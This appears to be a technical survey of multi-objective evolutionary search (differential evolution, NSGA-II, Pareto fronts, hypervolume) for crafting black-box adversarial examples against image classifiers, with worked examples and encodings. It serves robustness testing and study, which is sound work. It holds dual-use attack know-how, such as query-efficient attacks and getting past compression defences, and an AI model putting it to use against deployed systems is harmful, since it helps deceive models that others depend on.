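# Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms as search tools for adversarial attacks

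## Adversarial examples, evolutionary search and Pareto fronts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong but a person still recognizes the original content. For example, a classifier might label a slightly altered photograph of a frog as "deer". Researchers make these inputs mostly to measure a model's robustness, meaning how large a change it takes to make the model fail. They want to fool the model with a change that is hard to notice, but these aims conflict because small changes usually fail and changes large enough to fool the model easily are also easy to notice.

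Multi-objective evolutionary algorithms (MOEAs) are search methods suited to conflicts of this kind. They keep a population of candidate solutions, improve it through repeated variation and selection, and return a set of compromises instead of a single answer. They need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models whose inner workings are hidden. Researchers have used them for adversarial attacks since about 2019.

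### Adversarial examples and the size of a perturbation

Treat an image as a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the format of the widely used CIFAR-10 test set, has 3,072 of them. A classifier f assigns the label f(x), and y is the correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is another list of n numbers. In the definition that *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) gives, x + δ is an adversarial example if

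f(x + δ) ≠ y and d(x, x + δ) ≤ ε

where d measures distance and ε is a limit. Every entry of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the result is not a valid image. No human observer appears in the formula. It relies on someone having chosen ε small enough that both images deserve the same label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict it. Because the exact problem is hard, they combined the two conflicting aims into one objective, the size of the perturbation times a constant c plus the model's loss on the wrong label, and minimised it while searching over c.

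Their measurements also show why an attack needs a search. Adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images, but in directions that random sampling almost never hits. On a small network for handwritten digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise of strength 0.1, nearly twice as much, caused no errors, and noise of strength 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

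How small a perturbation is depends on the ruler, and four rulers are common. The l0 norm counts the changed entries, the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change. Apart from l0, which is a plain count, they all come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

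‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

with l-infinity as the limit for very large p. Two perturbations of a greyscale image show how far the norms can disagree:

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel changed by 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 64 pixels changed by 0.1 each | 64 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The two rows have the same l2 norm. An attacker who wants a sparse attack, which changes only a few pixels, would prefer the top row, while one who wants no pixel to stand out would prefer the bottom row. For colour images, l0 also depends on what is counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, so l0 on a CIFAR-10 image can reach 1,024. Counting the colour values separately can give 3,072 for the same perturbation. They also acknowledge that no norm measures human perception perfectly, which is one reason to look at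 more than one.

### What the attacker can see, and what it costs

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the architecture and training data, and can compute gradients, which give the direction of change that most increases the model's error for every pixel value at once. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the predictions. Score-based black-box attacks use the model's confidence in each label, while decision-based ones use only the final label. Because confidence changes gradually, an evolutionary search can use it to tell which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding. It cannot do this from the final label alone, which gives no information about progress until it changes.

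A targeted attack tries to make the model output one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, since an attacker could run a targeted attack on every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original input. An attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a working adversarial example) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which type of attack was used.

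The computational effort of an attack is usually measured in queries. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines a query as one evaluation of the target model on a single input image. An attacker without access to the gradient can estimate it by slightly changing one input value at a time, which takes two queries per value. A single step against Inception-v3, which takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, therefore requires 299 × 299 × 3 × 2 = 536,406 queries. NIST identifies the number of queries as the main difficulty of black-box attacks and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000.

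Evolutionary searches often use far more queries. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) compared several optimisers, allowing each a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, or about 250,000 queries per run on one image. That is practical for a developer testing a model in-house, but much less so for an outsider who pays per query or whose traffic an operator might notice.

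### The evolutionary loop

In *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the loop that nearly all these methods share. The algorithm starts with a population of candidates, often random ones. A fitness function scores each candidate, and the better ones are more likely to become parents. Variation then creates new candidates by mixing two or more parents (crossover) or by adding small random changes (mutation). The algorithm evaluates the new candidates, selects which old and new ones survive into the next generation, and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out or a candidate is good enough.

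GenAttack uses only six candidates on small images. Each begins as the original image plus random noise within a fixed l-infinity limit. Fitness is the logarithm of the confidence in the target label minus the logarithm of the summed confidence in all other labels. The fittest candidate passes unchanged into the next generation. To fill each remaining place, the algorithm draws two parents with probabilities that rise with fitness, takes each pixel value from one parent or the other, adds noise to a few randomly chosen values, and clips the result to the limit. It stops as soon as the model returns the target label. Fitness does not include the size of the perturbation, which is constrained only by the limit the attacker sets before the search.

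Alzantot and colleagues kept the population small to limit queries. They found that larger populations succeed in fewer generations, but each extra member requires another query per generation, and six was a reasonable balance.

Differential evolution, which Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997, takes its step sizes from the population itself. To make a new candidate y, it picks three members x₁, x₂ and x₃ and computes

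y = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃)

where the factor F, usually between 0 and 1, scales the difference. Suppose the three members change a certain pixel value by 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10, and F is 0.5. The new candidate then changes it by 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40. Early in the search the members lie far apart and the steps are long. As the population gathers in one region the differences shrink, and the steps shrink with them.

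A crossover rate CR determines, separately for each variable, whether the formula applies. In *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020), an entry takes the new value with probability CR and otherwise keeps the value from x₁. With 3,072 variables and CR = 0.1, a new candidate differs from x₁ in about 307 entries at most. *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) instead defines the rate as the probability that an entry comes from the parent, so a value of CR copied from one paper into another can have the opposite effect.

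In their five-pixel attack, success against one network stayed between 70.6% and 72.3% across eleven combinations of F and the crossover rates. That search had only 25 variables (two coordinates and three colour values for each of five pixels), so the result is weak evidence that these settings can be ignored in searches with thousands of variables.

Classic differential evolution ends each step by replacing the parent with the new candidate if the candidate is better. With one objective, this only requires comparing two numbers, but with two objectives "better" has to be defined first.

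### Dominance, the Pareto front and hypervolume

An attacker might score each of five candidate perturbations of one image by the model's confidence in the true class and the number of pixels changed, and want both numbers to be low.

| Solution | Confidence in the true class | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 10 |
| C | 0.30 | 40 |
| D | 0.65 | 25 |
| E | 0.05 | 400 |

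One solution dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it has lower confidence (0.60 against 0.65) and changes fewer pixels (10 against 25), so an attacker with these two aims would not choose D while B is available. No other pair has this relation. From A to B to C to E, confidence falls but the number of changed pixels rises, so these four are the non-dominated solutions.

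The Pareto front is the set of objective values of all solutions that no other solution dominates. Strictly, this means all possible solutions, including those nobody has found. A search returns an approximation, which here is (0.95, 0), (0.60, 10), (0.30, 40) and (0.05, 400).

A solution on the Pareto front is not necessarily an adversarial example. A is the untouched image. B does not change the predicted class, because the true class has a confidence of 0.60 and the other classes share only 0.40. E certainly fools a ten-class model, because at least one of the nine other classes must hold more than 0.10. Whether C fools the model depends on how the other classes share the remaining 0.70. Attackers who want only working examples have to add misclassification as a separate requirement.

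The most common score for comparing the sets of points from two searches is the hypervolume. Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define it as the size of the region that a set dominates, bounded by a reference point. For example, the reference point could be (1, 500), meaning full confidence and 500 changed pixels. With two objectives, the region is an area, and one can calculate it by adding up slices along the pixel axis, using the best solution available at each pixel budget.

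| Pixel budget | Best solution | Drop below full confidence | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | A | 0.05 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 |
| 10 to 40 | B | 0.40 | 0.40 × 30 = 12 |
| 40 to 400 | C | 0.70 | 0.70 × 360 = 252 |
| 400 to 500 | E | 0.95 | 0.95 × 100 = 95 |

The hypervolume is 359.5. Dividing this by 500 gives 0.719, which is how far the best available solution pushes the confidence below full certainty, averaged over all budgets up to 500 pixels.

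D adds nothing to the total, because B is better at every budget that allows D. If B were removed, however, D would be the best remaining solution for budgets from 25 to 40 pixels, and the total would fall by 6 instead of the 10.5 it would fall without D.

The hypervolume is popular because it is consistent with dominance. If every point in one set is dominated or matched by a point in another set, and the reverse does not hold, the second set always has the larger hypervolume. Its weakness in practice is that it depends on the reference point. Moving that point from 500 to 1,000 pixels raises the area that E alone contributes from 25 to 150 but does not change B's contribution, so hypervolumes from two papers are comparable only if both used the same reference point. Calculating the hypervolume also takes much more computation as the number of objectives grows, although with two objectives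 it only requires sorting the points and adding up slices of area.

### Why a black-box attacker would search this way

The simplest reason to use evolutionary search is that it needs only scores for its candidates, so it works without gradients. How many queries it saves depends on the attack it is compared with. GenAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, needed a median of 804 queries per success on CIFAR-10, against about 2.06 million for ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients one input value at a time. Better gradient estimators closed most of that gap. Against Inception-v3, under the same l-infinity limit, GenAttack needed 11,081 queries and a gradient estimator from the same year needed 14,737. Evolutionary search is competitive in such tests, but not far ahead.

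Evolutionary search has a clearer advantage where gradients are useless. For example, the number of changed pixels can only change in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient. Some defences have the same effect because they compress the image or round its colour values before it reaches the model. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, GenAttack succeeded on 89% of images behind JPEG compression and 95% behind colour rounding, while ZOO succeeded on 0% and 8%. However, the JPEG test allowed pixel changes three times as large as the usual limit.

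If there are many local optima, that is a further argument for keeping a population, since a single search path can get stuck in one of them. Zarzecki and Arabas ran a greedy attack on the same images from many random seeds, got different perturbations of varying quality, and concluded that local optima are numerous. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The attack stops growing the perturbation once the label flips and then trims one value at a time, and this procedure would end in different places even on a linear classifier.

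A multi-objective search gives the attacker a Pareto front. Suppose the attacker instead minimises the confidence plus a penalty λ for each changed pixel. In the example above, the search then returns A, the untouched image, if λ is above 0.035. It returns B if λ is between 0.01 and 0.035, C if λ is between about 0.0007 and 0.01, and E if λ is lower still. The attacker has to pick λ before knowing these thresholds, which will be different for the next image. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses Pareto ranking in its adversarial attacks to avoid the fine-tuning that weighted sums often require.

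In a single run on one CIFAR-10 image of a frog, Suzuki and colleagues minimised both the number of changed pixels and the total change, while requiring the confidence in "frog" to stay below 0.2. The final population held adversarial examples that changed from 15 to more than 400 pixels. They acknowledged that nothing guarantees these to be better than the examples earlier methods find. The full front is useful to a tester who wants to know how a model's weakness grows with the size of the change, but an attacker who already knows the acceptable number of pixels has little use for the rest of it.

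### From one objective to several

Work on evolutionary attacks began with *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017), which used differential evolution to change a single pixel. GenAttack followed in 2018. Two more attacks appeared in 2019: a five-pixel attack whose fitness function also penalised strong colour changes, and *POBA-GA*, a genetic algorithm that balances the attack's effect against the size of the perturbation. Both combined their objectives into one score per candidate. At a conference that same year, Suzuki and colleagues presented an attack that kept the objectives separate, and they knew of no earlier attack that had done so. At about the same time, Khare and colleagues attacked speech recognition with two separate objectives, transcription error and acoustic similarity to the original recording.

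Dominance-based selection and single-objective search both remain in use. *TESTNAV* (2026) applies NSGA-II, an MOEA that selects by dominance, to find combinations of ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, that badly degrade a model's performance while keeping the input faithful to the original. Its experiments cover four corruptions at six levels each, or 1,296 combinations, few enough to check one by one if each check takes little compute. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) instead uses a genetic algorithm with a single penalised objective to find one perturbation that works on many images. Its perturbations were smaller and caused more misclassifications than those found by existing methods.

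## Turning an attack into a search problem: objectives, constraints and variables

Before an evolutionary algorithm can run, the attacker has to choose the quantities to minimise, the conditions every solution must meet, and the numbers the algorithm may change. These choices determine what the final front contains, which in some formulations is at most one working attack.

The formulas below keep the earlier notation and add p_y(x + δ), the model's confidence in the correct label y after the change.

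### Objectives and constraints

The simplest formulation sets confidence against size:

minimise p_y(x + δ) and ‖δ‖

Suzuki and colleagues leave the choice of norm open. *PICA* (2021), a black-box attack on images, uses the l2 norm and requires every changed pixel value to stay within a set range. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) starts with three objectives: the confidence, the l0 norm and the l2 norm. It then drops the l0 norm, because a solution that does well on one norm may also do acceptably on the other. This is only sometimes true, because in the earlier comparison of norms, one changed pixel and 64 changed pixels gave the same l2 norm. To keep the number of changed pixels low, Wang and colleagues rely on an algorithm designed for problems in which most variables end up at zero.

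A different formulation makes fooling the model a requirement and compares two measures of size:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ and ‖δ‖₁, subject to p_y(x + δ) < T

The front now shows different successful attacks, from a few strong pixel changes to many weak ones. Suzuki and colleagues used this version, with T = 0.2, for the frog image described earlier.

A limit of 0.2 does not quite guarantee misclassification. A ten-class model could give "frog" a confidence of 0.19 and each of the nine other labels 0.09, and its answer would still be "frog". Misclassification occurs exactly when some other label has a higher confidence than y.

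When two candidates both break the constraint, Suzuki and colleagues' algorithm prefers the one that exceeds the threshold by less, which moves the search towards working attacks. With T = 0.2, for example, it prefers a candidate with a confidence of 0.35, which exceeds the threshold by 0.15, to one with a confidence of 0.60, which exceeds it by 0.40.

Suzuki and colleagues also give a formulation for attacks that must survive changes to the image, such as rotation. If τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the transformations, the attacker minimises three quantities:

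- the mean of p_y(τᵢ(x + δ)) over the transformations
- the standard deviation of p_y(τᵢ(x + δ)) over the transformations
- the size ‖δ‖

The standard deviation is included because a perturbation can have a low mean confidence and still fail at some angles. Suppose one perturbation leaves a confidence of 0.12 in the correct label at each of five angles, and another leaves 0 at four angles and 0.60 at the fifth. Both have a mean of 0.12, but the second fails at the fifth angle, and its standard deviation is 0.24 rather than 0.

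However, a perturbation that fails equally at every angle has a standard deviation of zero. In their rotation experiment, Suzuki and colleagues excluded such solutions by also limiting the confidence. A simpler objective would be the highest confidence over all angles, which measures the worst case directly. Either way, the attack takes more queries, because each candidate needs one per transformation.

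### The margin objective

Confidence in the correct label does not show how close the model is to a different answer. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024), in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, therefore use the gap between the two most likely labels. If c₁ is the highest confidence and c₂ the second highest, their first objective is

O₁ = c₁ − c₂, if the model still predicts the original label

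O₁ = −c₁, if the model predicts a different label

The second objective, O₂, is the number of changed pixels. O₁ shrinks towards zero as another label's probability approaches that of the original label, and a negative value means that the attack works. If the model gives "frog" 0.42 and "deer" 0.41, O₁ is 0.01. If a further small change swaps these two values, O₁ drops to −0.42. Because of this jump, every successful attack has a clearly lower O₁ than every failed one.

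*Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, by Williams and Li, uses a margin without the jump for untargeted attacks. This margin is the model's output for the correct label minus its output for a competing label, which would be −0.01 after the flip in the same example. Targeted attacks minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the target label.

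An attacker who sees only the final label cannot calculate the confidence or the margin. For attacks that replace words in a text, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, use the number of replaced words instead, because they had observed that replacing more words usually brings a text closer to fooling the model. Their first objective, which they maximise, is this number for a failed attempt and infinity for a success. Their second objective is to replace as few words as possible. These objectives conflict for failed attempts, so neither of two failures dominates the other unless they replace equally many words. The algorithm tries random replacements until one changes the label, and then discards a successful attempt when it finds another that replaces fewer words.

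### What an attack front contains

As the earlier example showed, the Pareto front of an attack includes solutions that do not fool the model. In many engineering problems, by contrast, every point on the front is a usable design. For example, a cheap, heavy bicycle and an expensive, light one both work.

The unchanged image is at one end of the front. Nothing can dominate it, because no perturbation is smaller than zero. Suzuki and colleagues add it to the starting population, expecting it to stay on the front until the search ends. The small perturbations next to it lower the confidence without changing the label.

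Perturbations at the other end push the confidence close to zero. Bartlett and colleagues point out that one easy way to do this is to change every pixel until the model no longer recognises the object. If a person cannot recognise it either, the result is a destroyed image, not an adversarial example. The useful solutions lie between the point where the label flips, which can be read from the model's output, and the point where the change becomes obvious, which a person has to judge.

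The attacker can choose how much of the front lies past the point where the predicted label changes. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin between the correct label and its strongest competitor as an objective, but replaces negative values with zero. All successful attacks then score the same on this objective, so the one with the smallest perturbation dominates every larger one, and the front ends where the label changes.

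Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for their text attack, which also gives all successes the same score. For a text of n words, their algorithm keeps at most n + 1 solutions, one for each possible number of replaced words, and at most one of these fools the model. With a 20-word sentence, up to 20 of the 21 solutions are failures. These failures are still useful starting points because most replace fewer words than the best attack found so far. If a new replacement makes one of them succeed, the result is usually an attack that replaces fewer words.

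Giving all successful attacks the same score suits an attacker who wants the smallest possible change. An attacker who expects the image to be compressed or resized may prefer a score that keeps falling after the predicted label changes, because the Pareto front then also includes larger perturbations that fool the model by a wider margin.

The shape of the front also depends on the model. Guo and colleagues plotted fronts for one randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, measuring perturbation size with the l2 norm. A normally trained model lost much of its confidence after a very small perturbation, while three models trained on adversarial examples kept theirs until the perturbation grew larger. One image is weak evidence for a general pattern, and the points came from a gradient-based attack rather than an evolutionary search. Still, a front that starts flat and then drops has a concave part, which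 is a problem for any method that adds the objectives together.

### Why a weighted sum misses some solutions

In the earlier example with five candidates, each non-dominated solution was the best choice for some value of the penalty λ, but this does not hold for every front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) sets out the standard theorems. If all weights are positive, the solution that minimises a weighted sum is always Pareto-optimal. Every Pareto-optimal solution is guaranteed to minimise some weighted sum only if the front is convex, meaning that it curves towards the corner where both objectives are low. The front is convex if the objectives are convex functions and the set of allowed solutions is convex, but a neural network's confidence is generally not a convex function of the pixel values.

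Three perturbations are enough to show the problem. U is the unchanged image. V changes 60 pixels and leaves a confidence of 0.45 in the correct label, while another label has 0.50, so V is a working attack. W changes 80 pixels and leaves a confidence of 0.02. None of the three dominates another. The attacker minimises the confidence plus λ times the number of changed pixels:

| λ | U (0.95, 0 pixels) | V (0.45, 60 pixels) | W (0.02, 80 pixels) | Lowest |
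|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.42 | W |
| 0.010 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.82 | W |
| 0.015 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.22 | U |
| 0.030 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 2.42 | U |

No value of λ selects V, because V beats U only if λ is below 0.0083 and beats W only if λ is above 0.0215. The attacker gets either no attack or one that changes 80 pixels, although 60 would have been enough. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the whole front is concave and a weighted sum can find only its two ends. In an attack, those are the unchanged image and the most heavily altered one.

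This affects the smallest attacks in particular, as a smooth curve shows. Suppose a model has two labels, and the best perturbation of size s leaves a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(s − 3)) in the correct one. The confidence starts at 0.95, falls to 0.5 at s = 3, where the label flips, and then levels off towards zero. Minimising the confidence plus λs returns the unchanged image if λ is above about 0.17, and a perturbation of size 4.26 or more if λ is lower. The method therefore misses the working attacks between sizes 3 and 4.26 whatever the value of λ, and the smallest attack it can find is 42% larger than necessary.

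Scaling the objective differently can remove the gap. In this two-label model, replacing the confidence with the loss on the wrong label, −log(1 − confidence), makes the whole front convex. The weighted sum is then smallest where the confidence in the correct label equals λ, so a λ just below 0.5 gives an attack that barely succeeds. Szegedy and colleagues used a loss of this kind in their combined objective. Real networks may not follow this curve. This scaling does not affect dominance, which depends only on which of two values is lower.

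Even a convex front is hard to cover with weighted sums. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that evenly spaced weights usually produce solutions that cluster in some parts of the front and leave gaps in others.

Setting a limit on one objective avoids the problem with concave parts. With at most 60 changed pixels allowed, minimising the confidence returns V. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* uses a soft version of such a limit and maximises

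Γ(δ) − λ · max(0, ‖δ‖ − ε)

where Γ measures how much misclassification the perturbation causes across many images. Perturbations within the limit ε pay no penalty, and larger ones pay in proportion to the excess. During the search, ε shrinks exponentially from 85 to 35, passing about 54.5 at the halfway point. The early generations can therefore use large perturbations to find a direction that works, and later ones have to make them smaller. Each run aims at one compromise, so an attacker who wants the whole front has to repeat it with different limits.

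### How to encode a perturbation

The choice of variables determines how large the search space is and which perturbations the algorithm can produce. The most direct encoding has one variable for every colour value, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 for an image of the size that many ImageNet classifiers use. The main alternatives need far fewer:

| Encoding | Image size | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour value | 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
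| Every colour value | 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| Brightness of 3 × 3 blocks | 224 × 224 | 5,625 |
| Shared cosine patterns (1, 5 or 10) | 224 × 224 | 848, 1,104 or 1,424 |
| List of changed pixels | 224 × 224 | 5 per listed pixel |
| 24 pixels with values −1, 0 or 1 | 32 × 32 | 96 |

In the block encoding, Suzuki and colleagues change the brightness of nine neighbouring pixels together. The image is 75 blocks wide and 75 blocks high, which gives 75 × 75 = 5,625 variables. The search can then no longer change a single pixel on its own or shift its colour. Wang and colleagues instead keep individual pixels but use an attention map to choose in advance which ones may change.

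Bartlett and colleagues, who use their encoding to compare several algorithms, store only the changes. Each candidate is a list, and each entry gives a pixel's row, column and new red, green and blue values. The list can grow or shrink, so the number of variables is not fixed. Three operators modify it, each with a probability of one third:

- **Add** inserts a randomly chosen pixel and adds random noise to its three colour values. It may then insert further pixels, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and so on.
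- **Delete** removes one entry, provided that the list has at least two. This gets rid of changes that do not help to fool the model.
- **Change** applies the differential evolution formula to the colours of a listed pixel.

The change operator needs an adjustment because different candidates usually list different pixels. If the three other candidates in the formula all leave a pixel unchanged, the formula returns the pixel's original colour and undoes the change. Bartlett and colleagues therefore treat the pixel as black in any of the three candidates that leaves it unchanged.

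With this encoding, the search starts near the unchanged end of the front, with only a few altered pixels, and adds more as needed. A random start with every colour value as a variable would alter nearly all of them at once. The list therefore suits sparse attacks, but it would become long and slow to build if the best attack needed weak changes across the whole image.

Williams and Li restrict the colours as well as the number of pixels. A candidate contains a fixed number of pixel positions, 24 for CIFAR-10 and 150 for ImageNet, and a change of −1, 0 or 1 for each colour channel of those pixels. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 sets a channel to its maximum, −1 sets it to its minimum, and 0 leaves it unchanged. Each pixel needs one variable for its position and three for its channels, so 24 pixels need 96 variables. These still allow more than 10⁸⁰ candidates, too many to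 check exhaustively.

The value 0 allows the attack to change fewer pixels than the fixed number. At the start, each channel gets a 0 with probability 0.3, so all three channels are 0 in about 3% of the listed pixels. Williams and Li also use the restriction to three values to simplify the objectives. They began with the loss, the l2 norm and the l0 norm, but dropped the l0 norm because they argue that, under this restriction, reducing the l2 norm also reduces the l0 norm.

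This is exact only if l0 counts colour values. The squared l2 norm then equals the number of changed values, before the image is clipped to its valid range. If l0 counts pixels, the two norms can rank perturbations differently. Changing one channel in each of two pixels gives a squared l2 norm of 2, while changing all three channels of one pixel gives 3, so the first perturbation has the smaller l2 norm but affects more pixels.

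An encoding can also enforce a constraint automatically. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, describe writing the perturbation as δ = ε · tanh(w). Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the search can use any values for w without changing any pixel value by more than ε.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, evolve the input vector of a generative network instead of pixels. The network turns this vector into an image. Their success rates reached 35% for handwritten digits and 75% for pictures of objects. These results are hard to compare with those of the other encodings because the network generates the whole image, so there may be no original image to measure a perturbation against.

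### The cosine-transform encoding step by step

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. For a block of N × N pixels, *QEBA* (2020) gives the formula that turns the strengths of these patterns, called coefficients, back into pixel values:

X(i₁, i₂) = Σ N(j₁) · N(j₂) · Q(j₁, j₂) · φ(i₁, j₁) · φ(i₂, j₂), with φ(i, j) = cos((i + ½) · j · π / N)

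Here X is the pixel value at row i₁ and column i₂, Q is a coefficient, and the sum runs over all pairs (j₁, j₂), with each index going from 0 to N − 1. The scaling factor N(j) is √(1/N) for j = 0 and √(2/N) otherwise. Larger values of j represent finer waves.

In an 8 × 8 block, adding 0.8 to the coefficient Q(0, 0) brightens all 64 pixels by 0.1. Adding 0.8 to Q(0, 1) instead changes the pixels by amounts that fall gradually from +0.139 in the first column to −0.139 in the last. Both changes have an l2 norm of 0.8, because the transform preserves Euclidean length.

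Suzuki and colleagues use this transform to build a perturbation from a small set of shared patterns. Their variable counts for a 224 × 224 image match blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and the procedure is then as follows:

1. Divide the image into 28 × 28 = 784 blocks and calculate the 64 coefficients of each block.
2. Read the alteration patterns from the candidate solution. Each pattern consists of 64 numbers, one to add to each coefficient.
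3. Read one whole number for each block from the candidate. Zero means that the block stays as it is, and any other number selects one of the patterns.
4. Add the selected pattern to the coefficients of each block.
5. Apply the inverse transform to turn the coefficients back into pixels, then submit the image to the model and measure how much it has changed.

With one pattern, the search has 784 + 64 = 848 variables. With five patterns it has 784 + 320 = 1,104, and with ten it has 784 + 640 = 1,424. These counts are low because blocks share patterns. The transform itself turns 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients, so giving every block its own pattern would require 784 × 64 = 50,176 variables, one per pixel.

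The encoding is a poor choice for sparse attacks because changing one coefficient usually alters all 64 pixels of a block. The numbers that select patterns are also only labels, so differential evolution may combine patterns 2 and 6 into pattern 4 even if pattern 4 resembles neither.

Other attacks use the cosine transform to remove fine waves from the search. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that random noise made only of coarse waves fools image classifiers far more often than ordinary noise, and suggests that the classifiers are more sensitive to coarse patterns. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) searches among the coarsest waves with a single objective. *GSBA^K* (2025) keeps 56 × 56 coefficients for each of the three colour channels of a 224 × 224 image, or 9,408 of 150,528. Suzuki and colleagues let all 64 coefficients of a pattern vary, so the evidence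 for coarse waves does not directly support their encoding.

### Direct and cosine encodings on VGG16

Suzuki and colleagues tested the cosine encoding on six ImageNet photographs in two experiments, targeting VGG16, a widely used image classifier. They present selected adversarial examples and report no success rates, so the experiments show that the encoding can work but not how often.

Their third experiment compares it with 3 × 3 brightness blocks on a photograph of a tabby cat. The objectives were the confidence in the correct class and the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared pixel change. A constraint kept the confidence below 0.4. They counted related labels, such as "tiger cat" and "Egyptian cat", as correct, since otherwise the attack could succeed by changing the label from one kind of cat to another. Before the attack, VGG16's confidence in three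 cat labels totalled 98.6%.

| Encoding | Variables | Top label after the attack | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 brightness blocks | 5,625 | Envelope | 13.6% |
| 1 cosine pattern | 848 | Jigsaw puzzle | 76.4% |
| 5 cosine patterns | 1,104 | Purse | 20.8% |
| 10 cosine patterns | 1,424 | Coyote | 35.2% |

All four searches fooled the model. Suzuki and colleagues found the changes less conspicuous with ten cosine patterns, but they judged this by eye on one photograph. The confidences in the table are not a sound basis for ranking the encodings either, because each row shows one example picked from a whole front. A fair test would have compared the complete fronts, for instance by hypervolume, and repeated the searches on many images.

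In the fourth experiment, Suzuki and colleagues applied the cosine encoding to five more photographs. This time they included a candidate with all variables set to zero in the starting population, which helped reveal the trade-off between confidence and size. Even this candidate had an error above zero, because converting an image to coefficients and back changes it slightly.

| Original label | Top label after the attack | Confidence |
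|---|---|---|
| Airliner | Aircraft carrier | 94.9% |
| Tiger cat | Leopard | 31.3% |
| Electric guitar | Eft (a young newt) | 19.7% |
| Plastic bag | Sock | 22.5% |
| Promontory | Alp | 17.8% |

The perturbations for the cat and the guitar included small numbers of bright pixels, while those for the other three images formed stripes. Some of the errors were more serious than others. Confusing a guitar with a newt is clearly wrong, but "alp" is a fairly close answer for a rocky headland. It counts as a successful attack only because Suzuki and colleagues accepted "cliff", "valley" and four other labels as correct for that photograph, but not "alp".

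## Selection by Pareto dominance: NSGA-II and its variants

NSGA-II, the most widely used MOEA, uses Pareto dominance to select which candidates survive each round of queries. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced it to fix three faults of its predecessor: slow sorting, the loss of good solutions between generations, and a spacing parameter that users had to set by hand. Its selection rule suits problems in which every compromise between the objectives is usable. Some attacks change the rule because not every compromise is usable in an attack.

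### One generation of NSGA-II

Suppose the population holds four candidates. Candidates A, B, C and D from the earlier example are the parents, and variation has produced E and the new candidates F, G and H. Suppose the model returns a wrong label whenever its confidence in the true class is below 0.4.

| Candidate | Confidence in the true class | Pixels changed | Fools the model | Candidates that dominate it | Front | Crowding distance |
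|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0 | No | None | 1 | Infinite |
| F | 0.90 | 4 | No | None | 1 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.60 | 10 | No | None | 1 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.65 | 25 | No | B | 2 | |
| C | 0.30 | 40 | Yes | None | 1 | 0.51 |
| G | 0.25 | 60 | Yes | None | 1 | 1.18 |
| H | 0.35 | 90 | Yes | C, G | 2 | |
| E | 0.05 | 400 | Yes | None | 1 | Infinite |

NSGA-II starts with non-dominated sorting. For each candidate, it counts how many others dominate it and lists the ones it dominates. The six candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then sets them aside and lowers the counts of the candidates they dominate. D drops from 1 to 0 and H from 2 to 0, so they form the second front. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the population size, but eight candidates make only 28 pairs, and comparing them takes almost no time relative to running the model.

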